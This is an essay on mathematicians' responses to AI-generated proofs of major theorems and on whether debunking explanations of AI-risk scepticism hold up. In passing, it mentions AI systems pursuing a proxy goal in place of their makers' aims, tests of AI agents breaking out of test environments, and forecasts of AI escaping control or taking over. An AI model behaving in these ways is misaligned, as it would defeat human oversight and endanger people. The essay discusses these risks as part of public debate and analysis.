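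The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a mixed reaction. She had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October papers included a proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. She found the paper horribly written and full of "alien craziness". But she could also feel vindicated, because many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture and she never had. She imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check.

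### Refusing AI and disbelieving in it

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, sorted his colleagues by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's stages of grief in a post on his blog, Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He found the first four well represented:

- Denial: members of the Association for Human Mathematics promise not to publish AI-generated work, and some renounce AI in their research altogether.
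- Anger: several mathematicians have written furious posts about AI and the companies that make it.
- Bargaining: an advisory group of senior mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, to release results responsibly and to pay for work on understanding them.
- Depression: a postdoctoral researcher considered leaving the field, and a PhD student wondered what the point was after ChatGPT proved, at the first attempt, a lemma on which the student had been stuck.

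Buzzard thinks many mathematicians are in one of these stages, but adds that some who hold such views would deny that they are grieving, and that he doesn't mean the labels as criticism. He is "extremely excited" himself, although four weeks earlier he had posted that Anthropic had beaten him to Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof he had been translating into Lean.

The people Buzzard puts under "denial" refuse to use AI, but they don't deny that it can prove theorems. They would have no reason to refuse its help if it couldn't give any. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, a prominent member of the association, has said he will "die on that hill", but he accepts results that AI has produced and complains that they teach people too little. The bargainers also take AI's ability for granted, since they ask companies to stop using it to prove theorems.

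Xiaolei Wu wrote that some people were still claiming that the solved problems in their fields weren't so important. Wu, who found almost all the major open problems of his own field, group theory, on OpenAI's list, had "already passed that stage", which suggests that he had once felt the same temptation. He had expected such results to come about a year later than they did. Tim Santens had considered one of the October theorems, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". After OpenAI proved it, he wrote that mathematical research would have to change massively.

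Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions used a favourite trick of his, on problems that "could not be farther apart". He warned colleagues against defensively falling back on "what we currently regard as human qualities in mathematics", because this would leave them with an ever smaller role. Santoro and Monin found a similar response in the laboratory, where people who had read about AI came to value distinctively human traits more.

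These responses came from people who chose to write publicly within days of the news, so they can't show how many mathematicians felt each way. The mood also changed quickly. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the tone of such responses "generally positive and encouraging", but his post appeared the day before the October release.

### Whether people have to understand a proof

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, argued in a lecture to the July congress that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", the work of explaining and checking a proof and finding the right version of it. In an interview a month before Alpöge's announcement, he said there had been "something romantic" about the heroic age, when a lone genius could spend seven years in an attic on one theorem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett,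 2026) quotes both the lecture and the interview.

De Toffoli and Duede go further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they put quotation marks around the word "proof". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A proof lets people see for themselves that a claim is true, without taking anyone's word for it.
2. For this they need to be able to grasp its ideas and share them.
3. Nobody can grasp the ideas in the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
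4. So it fails to do what proofs are for.

The second step is doubtful because anyone with a suitable computer can run a Lean proof through a checker. McBurnett did this with OpenAI's October proofs and found them internally consistent, though he understood none of them. He had to trust the software, but he didn't have to take OpenAI's word that the steps follow. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians often rely on results from areas they don't know, and that ordinary written proofs have gaps and small mistakes.

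Human proofs can also be too long for anyone to absorb. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of thousands of pages that many people wrote over decades. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understands each part of it. That may become true of the Riemann proof too. McBurnett reports that a team at Anthropic soon cut the proof to about 300,000 lines with Claude's help, and that a mathematician in Canada directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation.

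A readable argument can also be wrong. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a claimed 940-page proof written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The 17 million unreadable lines were better evidence that the theorem is true than Masullo's prose.

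De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case when they say that proofs should also provide insight. Buzzard remarked after the Riemann announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Scholze gives a smaller example about elliptic curves, equations that number theorists rank by how rich their solutions are. The two people who found a curve of rank 29 explained the geometry behind it. The newer curves of ranks 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

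### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's essay

People on social media have accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts by talking about understanding now that machines can prove theorems. The history of the four-colour theorem helps to answer this accusation, because mathematicians had the same argument about understanding fifty years ago, when no machine threatened to replace them.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must appear in every map. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours confirming that none of them could appear in a smallest map needing five colours. Many mathematicians were unhappy because nobody could check all the cases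 by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof, since no mathematician had surveyed the whole argument.

The ideas in the 1976 proof were human, and the computer only worked through the cases. People who objected to it then could not have been defending human superiority at finding proofs, so the objection doesn't depend on wounded pride. The comparison works like a swap test, because it replaces Claude with a much less threatening machine and the objection remains.

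William Thurston, a Fields medallist, discussed the dispute in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or its proof, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He mainly argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not only how they prove theorems.

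Thurston had learned this from experience. In the 1970s he proved major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the subject because he was cleaning it out. He thought plenty of good questions remained, and in his later work he took more care to give others the background they needed. A single human mathematician had therefore emptied a field, much as Wilton and others fear AI companies will.

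Mathematicians demanded understanding long before AI proofs, so those who demand it now are not inventing a new standard. De Toffoli and Duede's stronger claim, that an argument nobody understands isn't fully a proof, also has precedents, but most mathematicians rejected it in practice. They came to call the four-colour theorem a theorem, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a program similar to Lean had checked a complete proof. If mathematicians now refused that status to the Riemann hypothesis because no human can follow the argument, they would be holding Claude to a stricter standard than they applied to Appel and Haken. Tao does not do this. In *Math 2.0* (2026), he says that there is broad agreement on what makes a proof correct and that computers can check it.

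However, mathematicians have changed what they emphasize. Buzzard suspects that a few years ago many would have said the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Now they spend a lot of time explaining that the prizes are for the deepest ideas. He defends them by arguing that prize-winning proofs have always combined hard theorems with deep ideas, so nobody needed to say which mattered more. Kontorovich's remark about an instant Fields Medal shows that some still talked the older way in October.

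The coming years will show how sincere the new emphasis on explanation is. Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and rushes past the interesting ones. Mathematicians who say today that AI can't explain have set a test for it. If AI passes and they then say that explanation was never the point either, it will be fair to accuse them of changing their standard to avoid giving AI credit.

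### What the mathematicians' case shows about AI risk

Mathematicians felt the pain that the wounded-pride explanation describes, but few of them denied what the machines could do. This is an imperfect test of the explanation, because a computer-checked proof is almost impossible to deny, while a warning about superintelligence is a forecast, which people can dismiss more easily.

In July 2025, after AI systems had done well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted. The proof came 16 months later. Litt made an ordinary forecasting error, but he gave reasons for his caution, including the trouble AI had with long-term planning and consistency,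 and he added that developers might soon overcome some or all of these obstacles.

Someone can also accept the proofs but reject the capability premise of the safety argument. Tao calls AI's abilities "extremely jagged". He thinks mathematics suits machine learning unusually well because computers can check the answers, the work needs no contact with the physical world, and there is plenty of good data. AI does much worse at tasks that lack these features. On that view, a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be far from matching people at everything else.

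There is little evidence on whether the proofs changed anyone's mind about AI risk. The mathematicians who spoke about catastrophe had mostly been worried already. Aaronson, who was about to teach a course on AI alignment, used his post on the October release to urge colleagues to press AI companies on alignment and on "preventing a catastrophe for our whole civilization". Häggström has written about AI risk for years. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, published on 7 October, he put off commenting on the mathematics and recommended an interview about OpenAI's safety culture and Alexander's letter to Pinker. Coda Story reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will join OpenAI's safety team, but he has written at length about his fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and there is no sign that his opinion has changed.

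Nobody in this group said the proofs had made AI seem safer, either. Duminil-Copin wrote in August that mathematicians have a part to play in AI safety research, but he didn't feel qualified to discuss it and wrote about his own profession instead. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics told Buzzard that some of them had joined partly because they worried about what AI might do to humanity, though he doesn't say when the worry began.

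On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published the most prominent collective protest, a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Howlett (2026) explained in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that "misalignment" meant a conflict between the technology industry and mathematics. It did not refer to a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Tao uses the word in a sense closer to the safety argument's. He says that solving problems was a good proxy for the real aims of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but has become "misaligned" with those aims now that proofs are plentiful, so blindly optimising for it does harm. The goals premise describes the same kind of failure in a machine that has learned to pursue a stand-in for what its makers wanted. Tao was talking about the mathematical profession,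 however, and drew no conclusion about catastrophe.

Even a mathematician who took full account of the proofs might not become much more worried. If she had given each of the four premises a 50% chance, their combined probability would be about 6%. If she then raises the capability premise to 90% because of the proofs and leaves the others unchanged, the combined probability rises to about 11%. If she had instead given only a 10% chance to AI having the wrong goals, the combined probability would rise from about 1% to about 2%. Researchers who asked mathematicians only whether they feared extinction could easily miss such a change, so they would need to ask about each premise separately.

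## Whether explaining a rejection shows it to be mistaken

Suppose a psychologist proves that a mathematician rejects AI safety arguments because her pride was hurt when AI proved theorems. This explains the mathematician's opinion, but the opinion could still be right. A debunking explanation accounts for someone's belief in a way that is meant to show it is unjustified. Both sides of the AI debate give such explanations. Advocates of AI safety suspect sceptics of pride, fear or greed, and sceptics suspect advocates of being influenced by science fiction films.

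### The form of a debunking explanation

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the reasoning in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: so the person's belief is unjustified.

A process fails to track the truth if it would have produced the same belief whatever the facts were. Deciding what to believe by tossing a coin is the plainest case. Kahane also mentions a doting mother who would have admired her son just as much if he had done the opposite.

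In the mathematician's case, the causal premise is that hurt pride explains her rejection of the safety argument. The epistemic premise is that her pride would have led her to reject it whether or not AI was dangerous. If both are true, her belief that AI is safe is unjustified, but it may still be true. Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can never show that a belief is false. Similarly, if a forecast of rain came from a coin toss, we have no reason to believe it, but that doesn't show that the day will be dry.

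The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't count against relativity. For the premise to hold, the bias has to explain the belief so fully that good reasons played no part. Some causes are also good reasons. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a man who thinks his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. His memory both causes and justifies the belief.

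A belief first held for a bad reason can also come to be held for a good one. A researcher might first dismiss AI risk because she dislikes its advocates, then read the literature in order to refute them and find a real mistake in it. If she is now sceptical because of that mistake, her old dislike no longer matters. But if her dislike made a weak objection look strong to her, she has only rationalised her first reaction.

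### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from while ignoring the reasons for it. Kahane's example is a suggestion that Karl Marx got his ideas about alienation from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if he did, anyone who wants to reject those ideas has to find a flaw in his reasons.

The writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism" in 1941, after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that her husband only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

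Lewis compared this with checking a bank balance. If a man believes he has a lot of money in the bank, other people have to do the sum, rather than study his character, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. If they find a mistake, his wishes may help to explain it.

Nobody can yet do the whole sum for superintelligence, so people fall back on judgment, and a debunking explanation then has more force. It matters most in three situations:

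- A person has only an intuition, such as a feeling that the idea is silly or that disaster is obviously coming. Kahane argues that origins matter most where reasons run out.
- A listener relies on somebody's word and can't check the argument.
- Somebody counts how many experts hold an opinion.

An invented example shows how much a debunking explanation can change a count of experts. Of 100 researchers, 60 dismiss the safety argument without reading it. The other 40 study it, and 25 of them reject it. Counting everyone, 85% of researchers reject the argument. Counting only those who studied it, about 63% do. The debunker is right to discount 60 of the 85 rejections, but most of the people who studied the argument still reject it, and the debunker hasn't answered their reasons.

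A person can also misuse the method to avoid ever changing their mind. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. Anyone who does this has to consider whether they are biased too, and whether bias led them to make the accusation.

### Scepticism compared with science denial

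Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, gives the fullest debunking account of sceptics. He compares them with people who deny climate change, and fears that they will delay precautions in the same way. He thinks mistakes about AI may be harder to recover from than mistakes about the climate, because a sudden jump to superintelligence would be like the world warming by 100 degrees in a week.

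Yampolskiy says sceptics are intelligent and ethical, and gives several reasons why they go wrong. Some don't know the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument. Others have careers and shares that depend on unrestricted development. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth and that some may therefore reject even true information about it.

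But Yampolskiy also answers the sceptics' arguments one by one, so he is not simply a Bulverist. Some of his answers are very short. When sceptics object that people could always turn a dangerous AI off, he replies that computer viruses are already hard to switch off.

Yampolskiy defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus, so the comparison with denial depends on whether there is one. Climate scientists based their consensus on measurements. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, notes that they have thermometers, satellites, ice cores and decades of mature science, while the probability and mechanism of AI misalignment are still in dispute. It is also less clear whose agreement would count on AI. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* argued that AI researchers may be the best experts available but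 are not good ones, because they work on particular problems rather than forecasting where the whole field is going.

Yampolskiy would give most weight to AI safety researchers. He discounts web developers and psychologists, which would exclude Cegłowski and Pinker, and he warns that most AI researchers are not experts on safety either. However, people usually go into AI safety because they already find the danger plausible, so their agreement about it is weak evidence that it is real. Kahane mentions a similar problem in philosophy. Philosophers widely agree that a famous thought experiment refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself, but students who find the experiment unconvincing seldom become philosophers.

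Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about consensus. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he disputes the claim and adds that truth is not decided by vote. But then a sceptic can say the same about the consensus among safety researchers.

He concedes the main objection. He reserves "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and thinks "skepticism" is fairer for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. By that distinction, someone who still insisted in December 2026 that AI can't prove important theorems would be in denial, because anyone can run the proofs through a checker, while someone who doubts that AI will escape human control is disputing a forecast.

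The lack of measurements is not evidence that AI is safe, and people can take precautions against an uncertain danger. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* describes how people came to attack this idea, once basic to environmentalism, as a form of climate denial. AI safety advocates who call every doubter a denier could make the same mistake and lose people who would support strict rules because they think the chance of catastrophe is 5%.

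### Explanations of believers

Sceptics also have debunking explanations, some of which appear in the catalogue of arguments that Koçak and colleagues compiled from Lex Fridman's podcast. Two speakers said that a century of stories about robot takeovers had taught people to see a takeover as the natural next step. One said that prominent men of science were used to being the cleverest people around, and that AI threatened their status. Another compared talk of doom to a new religion, which is close to Wennerberg's suspicion that advocates enjoy the apocalypse. By contrast, six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delays in safety work. The researchers did not judge whether any of these arguments were sound.

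The evidence that films make people afraid of AI is patchy. Sceptics have also seen the same films, so films alone can't explain why one AI researcher is worried and a colleague is not. An advocate who can defend the four premises has reasons that don't come from a film, even if a film first made him curious.

Pleasure in apocalypse would satisfy the epistemic premise, because someone who enjoys the thought of the world ending will be drawn to the belief whether or not it is true. But it is difficult to show that this pleasure explains the belief. If it did, the person should keep their estimate of the risk high whatever happens, and should be just as attracted to other disasters. A researcher who lowers her estimate when a safety method works, or who worries about AI but not about asteroids, fits the theory badly. Nobody seems to have tested advocates for these patterns.

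Status anxiety has a different problem as an explanation, because people use it to explain opposite beliefs. Baum suggests that people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth, while the podcast guest suggested that people sound the alarm because their status is threatened. Either could be true of particular people. But if wounded pride is as likely to lead to alarm as to dismissal, knowing that someone's pride is wounded doesn't help predict which view they hold. A critic who already knows the person's opinion can use the same explanation for either one.

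A critic's essay, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, follows the order Lewis recommended. It first argues that the danger is improbable, on the grounds that humans have never gone extinct and forecasts should therefore start from a base rate of zero. Only after that, it discusses why so many sincere experts believe in the danger.

Taken literally, that starting point makes evidence useless. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Also, any species able to look back on its history will find that it has never gone extinct, whatever risks it faced. Humanity's long survival is still good evidence that old dangers, such as asteroids, seldom kill everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about a new technology.

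### Krueger's eight rules of thumb

People sometimes reject an argument quickly because they lack time, rather than out of pride or fear. If a researcher hears 50 alarming claims in a year and each takes 20 hours to examine properly, examining them all would take 1,000 hours, or about half her working time. She has to use rules of thumb to choose which ones to examine.

Krueger's *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* (2019) collects eight such rules, written from the point of view of a researcher who knows little about the subject. Krueger called them powerful and accurate in general, and admitted that the case for AI risk can at first look like belief in a flat earth. Some of the rules have become less convincing since then.

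| Rule of thumb | What had changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The people who warn are outsiders, not experts | Hinton, Bengio and researchers inside AI companies have given warnings |
| Alarm about new technology has a poor record | Little |
| Nobody can say how it would happen | Advocates have published detailed scenarios, though many of the details are doubtful |
| It comes straight from science fiction | Little, but the resemblance was always weak evidence |
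| Nobody can test it | Researchers can test parts of it, such as whether AI agents break out of a test environment |
| It is too extreme | Little |
| The AI systems I train are stupid | AI systems have proved theorems that defeated the best mathematicians |
| It is too far off to prepare for | Experts still disagree about timing, but AI has advanced faster than many of them expected |

A senior safety researcher complained under the post that Krueger had written some of the rules as deliberate straw men. Krueger knew, for example, that some experts were already worried. But the editor of an AI alignment newsletter, who knew the safety arguments well, found six of the eight rules compelling (all except the ones about outsiders and science fiction) and said that they made the case for AI risk less convincing. These six rules therefore have some weight even for someone who has studied the subject.

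The poor record of past alarms is probably the hardest reason to answer. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* supports it with a graph showing that the value of what humans consume has risen along a steady curve for about 12,000 years, through wars and plagues. Human extinction would break that trend. But the curve goes to infinity in 2047, so it can't be used to forecast any later year. One reader also objected that output could keep rising if machines were producing things for themselves and no humans were left.

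Another reader of Krueger's list pointed out that the rule about testing combines two ideas. Researchers do better work when they can quickly see whether they were right, and it is reasonable for them to avoid subjects where they can't. But someone who trusts only tested claims can't respond to any warning about a single future event. The reader's example was the biblical instruction to put lamb's blood on the door tonight to save a child, where a parent has to decide before seeing whether it works.

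### When a first judgment stops being reasonable

A rule of thumb can justify not studying a subject, but it seldom justifies confidence about the answer. A busy person can reasonably say "I haven't looked into it, and most such claims are false," but would need to know more to say "It's nonsense." Krueger was unsure whether researchers who had seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk had any duty to consider the argument, but he thought they should not refuse once somebody they respected had presented a good case.

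New evidence can also require a person to reconsider, particularly if it undermines the rule they relied on. A researcher who dismissed the danger in 2019 because her own systems were "dumb as doorknobs" had a fair reason at the time, but that reason no longer holds in December 2026. Even if she still has other reasons, such as the record of past alarms, she should be less confident than she was.

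She doesn't have to become an advocate. Suppose her rules of thumb led her to put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and she then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the warnings are right as if they are wrong. Her new estimate should be:

(0.01 × 5) ÷ (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 5%

She still thinks catastrophe very unlikely, but she has responded to the evidence. If she instead moves from the rule about stupid machines to the one about outsiders, and then to the one about extreme predictions, while her estimate stays at 1%, the rules probably don't explain her estimate. That would be some evidence for the epistemic premise, because her opinion stays the same whatever happens.

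People who accept AI safety arguments should pass the same test. One commenter on the *Formalizing* post thought that Yudkowsky's account of AI implied a 99% risk, but lowered this to 60% because persuasive theories have often failed. That is still very high, but the commenter was applying a sceptic's rule of thumb to a theory they found convincing.

### Scepticism that names its premises

Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. The philosopher David Thorstad is a counterexample. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he discusses Chalmers and Bostrom at length. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but disputes that self-improving machines would then become vastly more intelligent at an accelerating rate.

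The rate matters because ordinary exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, or 20 years if it doubled every two years. An intelligence explosion usually requires hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad wants very strong evidence for claims of hyperbolic growth because it tends to level off. In a 1960 model, the world's population became infinite in 2026, but it is actually a little over eight billion.

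He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

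Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If a program spends nine tenths of its time on steps that engineers can make *s* times faster and one tenth on steps they can't improve, its total speed increases by:

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *s*)

However large *s* becomes, the program never runs more than ten times faster.

An advocate can answer these points. Engineers can sometimes replace a slow program with one that avoids the bottleneck. The history of chips also shows that enough extra effort can make up for falling productivity, and AI systems might supply that effort by doing the research themselves. Thorstad replies that ideas get harder to find whoever is looking, and that even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement. The outcome then depends on whether the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty, and people can measure both as AI develops. The proofs of 2026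 don't settle this, because they show how capable AI has become but not how much work each further improvement will take.

Even if Thorstad is right, he has refuted only part of the capability premise. A system could be dangerous when it is somewhat more capable than people, long before it is as far beyond them as they are beyond mice. But if he is right, a sudden takeover is less likely, and people have more reason to expect time to correct their mistakes.

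Sceptics who write for newspapers and social media seldom number their premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses numbered premises to reconstruct three popular arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger lies in human frailty, and that people will have many checkpoints at which to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues attributed no argument to any one person, because they wanted to assess the best version of each. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the numbered premises against what the critics wrote.

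The distraction argument, in their version, begins with four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the debate on policy and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future systems.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues then ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anybody. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the fear. More money could also pay for work on both present and future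 risks.

A critic can be wrong on one of these three questions and still be right on the others. Showing that warnings had attracted investors, as the sales-pitch charge assumes, would repair one part of the argument, but the critic would still have to show that the money distracted people from present harms. The distraction argument is also separate from objections to the four premises of the safety argument, because a subject can take attention from other problems and still be a real danger. Thorstad has made both kinds of argument, including a version of the distraction argument in a 2024 blog post.

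Advocates can look for flaws in their own arguments. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) divided the argument for existential risk into steps, gave the reasons for each and listed the holes she saw, although she had spent years among people worried about AI. A critic who attributed her views to her social circle would also have to explain why she listed those holes.
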